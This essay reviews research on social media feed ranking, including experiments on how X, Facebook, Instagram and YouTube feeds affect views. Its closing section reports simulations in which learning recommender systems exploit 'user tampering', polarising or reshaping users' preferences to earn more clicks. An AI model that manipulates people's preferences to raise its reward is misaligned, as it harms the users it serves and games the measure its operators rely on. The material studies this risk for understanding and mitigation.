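A different formula wouldn't avoid the problem either. Counting only the minutes that people later call worthwhile gives 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for A and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for B, if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers watch for equally long. B ranks higher, and there is no w to choose. But this formula counts a regretted minute as zero, when it might be better to count it as a loss. It also assigns no value to an idle quarter of an hour that the viewer didn't mind but would never call worthwhile.

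In November, the European Commission told TikTok to rely less on viewing time and more on what users explicitly say they want, which in effect meant using a larger w. A benevolent system would also need a larger w, and its operator would have to justify the value it chose.

### Why watching is poor evidence of wanting

Economists distinguish revealed preference, which they infer from what people do, from stated preference, which is what people say they want. They have traditionally trusted revealed preference more, because saying you want something commits you to nothing and people like to make a good impression. Engagement-based feeds likewise treat what a person watched as what that person wanted.

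In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

In their model, a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self responds only to the current video, and with probability p it carries her straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each video, but watching means giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to her.

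She therefore watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average before she has had enough. After that, impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p), each of which costs her W. Her average benefit from a session is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

Take a viewer who wants four videos on average (q = 3/4), with v = 2 and W = 1. As the operator finds videos that appeal more to impulse, this happens:

| Chance that a video triggers the impulse (p) | Average videos per session | Average benefit to her |
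|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 7 | 1 |
| 9/10 | none, because she stops opening the app | 0 |

In the last row, a session would average 13 videos and leave her worse off by 5, so her reflective self decides not to start one. Until then, the operator sees only growing engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues use the model to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

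The operator could also have reached seven videos per session by finding material that held her interest longer. With q = 6/7 and no impulsive viewing, she would watch seven videos on average and gain 7 instead of 1. Session length alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. In the model, the operator cares only about users' welfare, so the harm comes entirely from misreading behaviour. A benevolent AI system would make the same mistake if it had only watch time to judge by.

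The model is theoretical and doesn't establish how large p is on any real feed. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the true ones. That seems right for someone who is annoyed to find they have been watching until one in the morning, but it is less obvious for someone who planned to watch a documentary, ended up watching a baking contest and enjoyed the evening.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy. He starts from Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are about the desires one wants to have or act on. A smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke acts against a second-order desire whenever she lights up. Brown argues that being authentic partly means acting on desires one endorses, and that feeds work against this because the behaviour they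 learn from is a poor guide to the desires people endorse.

Brown imagines that he scrolls past one video and watches another for twelve seconds. The log would be the same in six different cases. He may have enjoyed the second video and want more. It may have caught his eye although he has no preference between the two, or thinks the first would have been a better use of his time, or thinks both are a waste of it. He may have kept watching because he hated it. Or his spouse may have started talking to him, and he wasn't watching at all.

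Brown is right about a single view, but a feed has thousands. If the viewer often presses "not interested" after such videos, or searches for something else, the system can rule out some of the explanations and learn his tastes quite well. It would have more trouble with a wish he never acts on, like the smoker's, which is the kind that interests Brown. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% used them through the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Their earlier behaviour had given no sign that they wanted to use their phones less.

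Brown also sees a benefit in recommendations people didn't ask for. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian themes. She would probably not have considered the question if they had offered only what she requested. Brown wants platforms to ask people what they want and to explain their suggestions, but admits that more control could mean fewer discoveries of this kind.

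### Asking people what they want to see

If behaviour is poor evidence, a feed could rank by what people say they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how different the result would be. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also obtained the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether each tweet was political and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

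The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's or another political side | +0.24 |
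| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked Twitter's selection very slightly better than a list of the newest tweets. They liked its political selection less, although Twitter's own trials had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. This is good evidence that, at least for politics, what keeps people engaged differs from what they say they prefer.

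Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing people fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common as before. The feed also did not differ significantly from Twitter's in its effect on how readers felt about either side. People given the feed they asked for would therefore have found it more pleasant, but they would have seen less of what their political opponents thought.

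This drawback might be smaller on a real platform. About half of the twenty tweets were there because Twitter expected them to provoke a reaction, so there were few polite tweets from the other side for the new ranking to include. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the participants had not asked for that rule, and the researchers added it because they thought it would be good for public debate, an idea that others have since tried on live feeds.

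The study measured immediate reactions to single tweets, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Its third feed was a simulation that nobody scrolled through, so we don't know whether people would have used it for less time or come to find it bland.

A newer study suggests the type of engagement matters. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal freedom, and used a language model to detect the same values in the posts available to them. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with those X's ranking promoted, so the ranking tended to favour posts expressing values people cared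 about less.

The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. X's code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and then receive more of them. They have not tested this directly, and their analysis of individual engagement covers only 149 people. They also collected the feeds in autumn 2024, before X moved to its present model. If they are right, X could bring its feed closer to users' values by changing one weight, without having to ask users anything.

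### The platforms' reply

Companies answer that they stopped ranking by clicks and minutes alone long ago. They ask samples of users whether a post or video was worth seeing, train models to predict how everyone else would answer, and check whether people are still using the service months later. They argue that people who regret their time on an app will eventually leave, so a company that wants to keep them has to give them something they value.

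Some public evidence supports the first part. Milli and colleagues summarise a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms. The experts agreed that many platforms include predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can improve retention, the share of users who keep coming back. However, Milli and colleagues describe the use of such answers as minimal. One reason is that people fill in surveys far less often than they watch, so a system has much less survey data to learn from. Another is that advertising revenue depends on how much time users spend on the platform.

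The companies have published little that would let outsiders judge how much weight the surveys have. In live trials of YouTube's Gemini-based model, a metric called "Satisfaction" rose by 0.06% for longer videos and 0.39% for Shorts, but He and colleagues don't explain what it measures. None of the 15 actions in X's May notes is an answer to a survey. The closest is "not interested", which shows what annoys people but not what they were glad to have seen.

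Retention is a better goal than minutes, since an operator who drove people away would at least see it fall. But it is a crude measure of benefit. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the viewer whose benefit has fallen from 4 to 1 still opens the app, because 1 is better than nothing. Retention drops only when using the app becomes worse than doing without it. In practice it may not drop even then, if her friends post nowhere else or the rival apps have much the same feed.

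## What experiments show feeds change in their viewers

A feed that ranks posts changes what people see almost by definition. It may also change what they do, such as how long they stay and which accounts they follow. The most contested possible effect is a preference shift, a change in what a person wants or believes because of what a system shows her. A benevolent system could reconcile anyone with the other political party only by shifting preferences, and critics who accuse YouTube or Facebook of radicalising people assume such shifts already happen.

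If people who watch a lot of far-right videos hold far-right views, that doesn't show the videos changed their views, since they may have chosen the videos because of views they already held. Even counting clicks on recommendations overstates what a recommender system causes. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. In a simple count, that click is an effect of the system, although she might have searched for a hat anyway. Studies that counted this way attributed roughly 10–30% of a site's activity to recommendations, which is probably too much.

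Measuring a feed's effect means comparing what the same person would see, do and think under different feeds. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but researchers can randomly assign many people to different feeds, so that the groups differ on average only in the feed. To study only what people see, researchers can use software instead of people.

### What YouTube serves to someone who doesn't choose

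In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) selected the YouTube histories of 125 people from the browsing records of a panel of nearly 88,000 Americans. Of the 125, 32 watched almost entirely centrist news and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right material. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four.

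One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always took the top suggestion in the "Up Next" panel, which is close to what autoplay does. A third picked at random from that panel, and the fourth picked at random from the home page. Because all four had identical histories before this stage, any consistent difference between the first account and the others had to come from the person's choices.

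The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The recommendations also didn't become more extreme as the accounts kept watching. If the woman with the bicycle had been a devoted follower of far-right channels, "Up Next" would probably have shown her less partisan videos than she would have chosen herself.

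The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone's interests change. They gave accounts a far-right history, then switched them to a centrist's viewing. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the panel beside the video after 30 to 40 videos of the new viewing, whether the account had watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The home page adjusted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

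This is good evidence that YouTube in 2023 was not pushing typical users towards extremes. It covers only desktop computers and the period after YouTube began demoting borderline content in 2019. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how the recommender system responded.

A deeper limitation is that the method treats a person's own viewing as a measure of her preferences, which earlier recommendations may have helped to form before the 60 videos began. The experiment can show that YouTube's recommendations moderate the viewing of somebody who already likes far-right channels, but not how she came to like them. Audits that use automated accounts can't detect changes in preferences at all, because software has no opinions. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, which found that TikTok showed the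 study's automated accounts more Republican-aligned material than Democratic, has the same limitation.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a feed can change opinions comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, X's users could choose between the "For you" tab, which an algorithm ranks, and the "Following" tab, which is chronological, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's cooperation. They used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They asked participants which tab they normally used, then paid them a few dollars to use a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the surveys at both the start and the end.

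Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one with about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed and one with about 3,760 who had been using the algorithmic feed. In each, roughly half switched to the other feed and the rest kept the one they had. The table gives the averages for people who started with the chronological feed and compares the effects of switching in each direction.

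| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Priorities shared with Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
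| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. The individual estimates are imprecise; for Zelensky, the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 13 points. Because testing many questions makes it more likely that some differences arise by chance, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the algorithm had no effect, a difference that large would have a 0.4% probability of arising by chance. The change is small, enough to take a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile after seven weeks of ordinary use.

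People changed their minds about particular issues and news stories, but their partisanship (which party they identified with) and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own political side and towards the other) did not move in either direction. The estimates for these two measures were precise enough to rule out all but very small effects. The changes of opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure of this.

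The algorithm's selection was less one-sided than these results might suggest. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while the liberal share was about a third in both. The feeds differed much more in who was posting. News organisations' share fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

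Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found X's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. He had owned X for several months by the time of the experiment, but his ownership may not explain the conservative tilt. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggested that the shift could be a by-product of ranking for attention. On his account, the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative in that country at that time, and the same method might push people leftwards elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish his explanation from deliberate favouritism.

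### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. Too few participants can't explain this, since the switching-off half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other half. An effect as large as the one from switching on would have been easy to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the accounts people follow explain the difference. Someone who switches to the algorithmic feed sees posts from strangers and follows those whose posts she likes. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she stops seeing posts from strangers but still sees posts from the accounts she followed.

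Some of the data support this. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, those who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. But people who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

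The researchers, however, combined evidence from two groups, one that was starting to follow new accounts and another that had followed its accounts for a long time, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. It would take a longer experiment to show that the algorithm's effect on people's opinions persists because of the accounts they now follow.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. People who used the chronological feed in 2023 had rejected the default, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers found that the results held after they adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they didn't measure. For example, people with a strong desire for control might respond differently to a feed that someone else arranges. Many of these people had presumably used the algorithmic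 feed and left it, so they are an unusual group from which to learn how new users respond to the algorithm.

I would still regard accounts as the most plausible explanation, partly because studies of leaving social media altogether fit it.

Deactivating an account cuts users off from the people they follow as well as from the ranking. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, a 2018 experiment found that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. Another in 2020 found fewer votes for Trump among those who left, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

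### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Before the X study appeared, the best-known evidence came from a partnership between Meta and outside academics. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months around the election. Those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Yet their political knowledge, affective polarization and views on issues did not differ detectably from those of people who kept the algorithmic feed.

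Two other experiments in the same project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The other reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that neither measurably changed polarization. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that they did not know why attitudes had not changed. They suggested that the experiments might have been too short, that the platforms might already have been around for too long, or that people had other sources of information.

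Critics have also disputed what the project compared. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its normal feed during the experiment, some to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using separate data from Meta, the critics found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

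This matters most for the claim that Facebook's algorithm protects people from unreliable material. The original study found 41% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 units of it, the algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency changes had cut that figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 59/0.76, or about 78 units, which is 22% less than the chronological feed. The true correction is probably smaller, because the election came nearly six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of misinformation after the election could affect their estimate.

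The criticism weakens the finding about attitudes less. People in the chronological group did have a different feed for three months, and their opinions didn't diverge from those of the other group. But we can't say whether their opinions would have diverged from those of people using Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

It is also unclear how much the academics knew. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the emergency changes were public knowledge but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Iyer reports that Wagner had earlier called the studies rigorous but complained that Meta set the agenda. The X experiment did not depend on the company in this way, but it had a smaller sample and relied mostly on participants' own reports of which tab they used.

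### Slanted recommendations on video

Unlike the experiments above, the four in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had people watch one video after another. The researchers built an imitation of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans. In the first three experiments, each participant began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some people got balanced recommendations, with two on each side of the issue, while others got slanted ones, with three that agreed with the previous video and one that disagreed. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

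The slant changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often when the recommendations were slanted, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. It also changed how long some groups stayed, by as much as 7 minutes. But it had very little effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most differences were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

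These results are weaker evidence about slanted feeds than the number of participants suggests. Each participant made at most four choices, so a difference of 12 percentage points is about half a video, and a difference of 6 points is about a quarter of one. Swapping half a video probably wouldn't change many minds about gun control. The experiments do show that viewers who can choose will partly resist a slant, or at least won't follow it mechanically.

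The fourth experiment is more relevant to passive viewing because participants couldn't choose what to watch. They saw a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, a setup Liu and colleagues compare to autoplay and Shorts. To test the popular theory that feeds lead people down a "rabbit hole", some sequences became steadily more extreme and others stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity made no detectable difference, but moderates who watched conservative videos finished with somewhat more conservative opinions than moderates who watched liberal ones.

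### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Switching the algorithm off changed no political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X, and affective polarization stayed the same on all three platforms. Switching the algorithm on changed opinions on X, and this result needs explaining.

Short exposure can't fully explain why some experiments found no effect. Meta's experiment lasted three months and found none, while the one on X found an effect in seven weeks. Short exposure is a much better explanation for the results of the YouTube experiments, which lasted less than half an hour. Liu and colleagues reply that persuasion experiments often find effects after a minute or two of exposure. That is fair, but participants in those experiments usually see one message designed to persuade them, whereas the YouTube participants saw a slightly different mixture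 of videos.

The starting point explains more. Everyone in Meta's experiment came from the algorithmic feed, often after years of using it, and so had already followed the pages and joined the groups it had suggested. On this view, the Meta study resembles the half of the X experiment that took people off the algorithm, which also found no effect. Nobody has run the other half on Facebook by giving the algorithm to people who weren't using it, so this explanation fits the evidence but hasn't been properly tested.

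The choice of questions probably matters too. Gauthier and colleagues asked about criminal investigations and a war that were in the news that summer, and opinions on these may change more easily than party loyalty. Studies of polarization measure the distance between the two sides, so they would miss a feed's effect if it moved both sides equally, such as slightly to the right. But easily changed opinions can't explain why switching the algorithm off on X had no effect, since both groups answered the same questions.

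Platforms also differ in how much politics they show. About half the posts that participants in the X experiment saw were political. On Facebook, posts with links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw around the 2020 election, according to Iyer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since people also discuss politics without linking to news, but the gap is so wide that Facebook users very likely saw less politics. The topic of the posts may matter less than their tone. Moving hostile posts up or down on X did change affective polarization in an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which suggests that the null results don't reflect a fixed limit on how much feeds can change their viewers.

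Finally, all these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that her friends had found through the algorithm, written by people who had learned what it promotes. A company that changes its ranking for all users can shift a person's opinions both through her own feed and through the feeds of everyone around her, but the experiments described here measure only the first effect.

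We might expect b to be large, because politicians and journalists would adjust what they post, and people would hear about the new material from friends who had seen it. It could also have the opposite sign from a, for example if opponents noticed the change and organised against it. This gap in the evidence is a problem for anyone considering a benevolent system, which would presumably operate on everyone at once.

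### Years of exposure, and children

The longest of these experiments lasted three months, but many people have used feeds every day for more than ten years. We can't multiply the effect of seven weeks to get the effect of ten years, because we don't know whether opinions drift steadily, move a little at first and then stop once a person has followed the accounts she likes, or return to where they were when the news changes. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people once at the end, so we don't know how long even their own result lasted.

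Short experiments on ordinary users can also miss rare but serious effects. If a feed radicalised one person in a thousand, an experiment with 5,000 participants would include about five such people, and their answers would barely change the average. Liu and colleagues say that their samples are already close to the largest researchers can recruit for such time-consuming studies, and that smaller effects may never be detectable under controlled conditions.

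The platforms have also changed. X replaced its ranking model after 2023, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news had become less prominent in Facebook's feed than it was during Meta's experiment. Nearly all the evidence is American and concerns politics. It shows little about whether feeds change people's tastes, moods or feelings about their bodies, which are the main worries about teenagers.

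Almost no children took part in these experiments. Meta's experiments included only adults, and the average participant in the X experiment was about 50. People of that age have had decades to form opinions from newspapers, colleagues and family, while a thirteen-year-old may be forming hers for the first time, with TikTok as a main source. Results from middle-aged users of X therefore shouldn't be used to reassure parents. Feeds might affect children much more than adults, or friends and school might matter so much at that age that feeds add little.

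Meta's settlement with the states could provide some evidence, because the company must now offer American teenagers a chronological feed. But teenagers who accept will differ from those who decline, so comparing the two groups would have the same problem as other correlations. If Meta instead randomly varied when in the ten-day window each new account received the offer, researchers could compare teenagers who differed only in that timing, although ten days would be a very short experiment.

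## Systems that learn to change the viewer

If a feed can shift what people want, even slightly, a system that learns from its own results might learn to do so because it increases its reward. This can happen without anyone intending it. Rewarding the system for engagement over many videos, instead of for the next one, may be enough.

Suppose a system can show a viewer item A or item B, and its reward is her engagement. A yields 0.5 each time and leaves her taste unchanged. B yields 0.4 the first time, but it changes her taste and yields 0.9 afterwards.

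| | First showing | Second showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B twice | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that counts only the next showing picks A, but one that counts the next two picks B. B's lead grows with more showings, and after ten the totals are 8.5 for B and 5 for A. Engineers usually give later rewards less weight, but B still wins unless they discount those rewards heavily. If the second showing counts for a fraction g of the first, B wins over two showings when 0.4 + 0.9g is greater than 0.5 + 0.5g, which is true when g is above 1/4.

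Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the system tends to find sequences like this one. It can learn them without a concept of taste, from data in which runs beginning with B end with higher totals. These totals don't measure whether the change is good for the viewer, and B could be her first opera or a commentator who makes her furious with her neighbours.

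A one-step system can still change her taste. If it shows her B once, perhaps to gather data, B will yield 0.9 from then on and the system will keep showing it. But unlike the two-step system, it has no incentive to cause that change.

### Why companies look further ahead

X's published ranking score has a horizon of roughly one step, since it adds up a user's predicted reactions to a single post. Companies have a good reason to use longer horizons. Suppose item C is clickbait that yields 0.6 once but disappoints the viewer, so that everything afterwards yields 0.3. A one-step system picks C over A. Over two steps, C totals 0.9 and A totals 1.0, so a two-step system picks A. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

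A longer horizon therefore removes the incentive for some kinds of influence and creates it for others. It also makes slow influence possible, since a system trained to look only three steps ahead can't learn a ten-step plan. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the two-step example for a simple setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after changing from one to the other. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the best plan over a long enough horizon always includes changing the person. In the two-step example those averages are 0.9 and 0.5, so the condition holds.

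### What the simulations found

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that rewarding a system only for the next click can fail to stop it from learning to change its users. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. The incentive to change users may stay hidden from the system because its training never connects its choices with their later effects. A different training method can then reveal the incentive, even though the goal is the same.

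Krueger and colleagues tested this with very small problems. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses between two moves, one of which subtracts half a point now and adds a full point to the next round. Learners were rewarded only for the current round, so they should never have made this move, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, a tuning method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often made the move. A learner inclined to make it had probably made it in the previous round too, so it scored well in the current one and the method copied it.

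Tuning wasn't the only cause. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, gave up immediate reward 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

The same team then simulated a news site. Showing an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so tests on a weak system might miss the drift that a more accurate one would cause.

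The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so they found only that the training method increased it. As a remedy, they tried rotating the learners through parallel copies of the problem, so that each learner's investment benefited the next learner instead of itself. This worked well in the small problems but not on the news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, named the problem "user tampering" and proposed a test for it. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences. The test doesn't refer to intentions, and it allows for accidental influence.

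The simulated system makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. In the simulation, posts from the opposing side also make partisans more likely to click on posts from their own, an assumption loosely based on experiments with real social media users.

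After training with Q-learning, the system treated the left-wing users in three phases. For about the first quarter of the session, it tested their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. For the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. For the rest, it showed them left-wing posts, which they were now keener on. It did the same with right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise. The pattern also appeared with four users who weren't included in the training.

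The second phase can gain more clicks than it loses. Showing the strong left user seven right-wing posts in place of left-wing ones loses about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks. The simulation capped the chance of a click at 75%. If the user reached that cap, 15 later posts would bring in up to 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks.

However, a much simpler system, which picked sources at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But about three of the ten random posts came from the opposing side and polarised the user anyway, so the comparison mainly shows that polarising users systematically earned little more than doing it by accident.

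### What the changed viewer thinks

A system that changes its users' preferences will look successful if it is judged only by the changed preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore scores the same recommendations in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, their preferences at the start, and the preferences they would have developed with a feed of randomly chosen items.

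Their simulated users gradually came to prefer what they expected to see, following a model from economics. The researchers also made users' choices less random in some regions of taste, so that a system could earn more reward by moving users there. A system trained by reinforcement learning moved nearly all users to one such region. A one-step system had a weaker effect of the same kind. The researchers then retrained both kinds of system on a score that weighted the three judgements equally.

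| Average score over a session | Preferences at the time | Preferences at the start | Preferences with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, combined score | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, combined score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores highest of the four on the usual measure, in the first column, but what it showed people had slightly negative value by the preferences they started with. Using the combined score largely prevented this, but engagement was 5.28, which is 30% below the 7.49 for ordinary reinforcement learning and also below the figure for the ordinary one-step system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it would matter to a company that sells advertising.

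A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the team also trained a model to estimate them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The model predicted reasonably well how preferences would change under a feed it had no data on, and a system trained against these estimates did almost as well on the combined score. This is encouraging, but the simulated users were far simpler than people, and "preferences" here means whatever drives the next choice, which is a poor guide to what people want in the long run.

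### Do real feeds do this?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of both papers by Carroll and colleagues, gave the best-known version of the worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a system rewarded for clicks will learn to make people more predictable, and that this may push them towards extreme views because extremists' clicks are easier to predict.

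The first part of the argument is sound. If one user clicks on 90% of political posts and 10% of sports posts, a system can get a click nine times in ten by showing only political posts. If another user clicks on half of each, the system can't get clicks on more than half of the posts it shows, whichever it selects. It would therefore get more clicks if it could make the second user click like the first. The experiment on X suggests that feeds can change opinions a little. The remaining question is whether training finds and uses such effects, and the evidence for that comes from simulations.

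In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The X experiment measured a shift in opinions, but it can't show whether X's system had learned to cause the shift because it was profitable. It seems simpler to explain the shift as a by-product of ranking for attention. In their YouTube audit, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations were less partisan than what heavy viewers of far-right channels chose themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a general push towards extremes.

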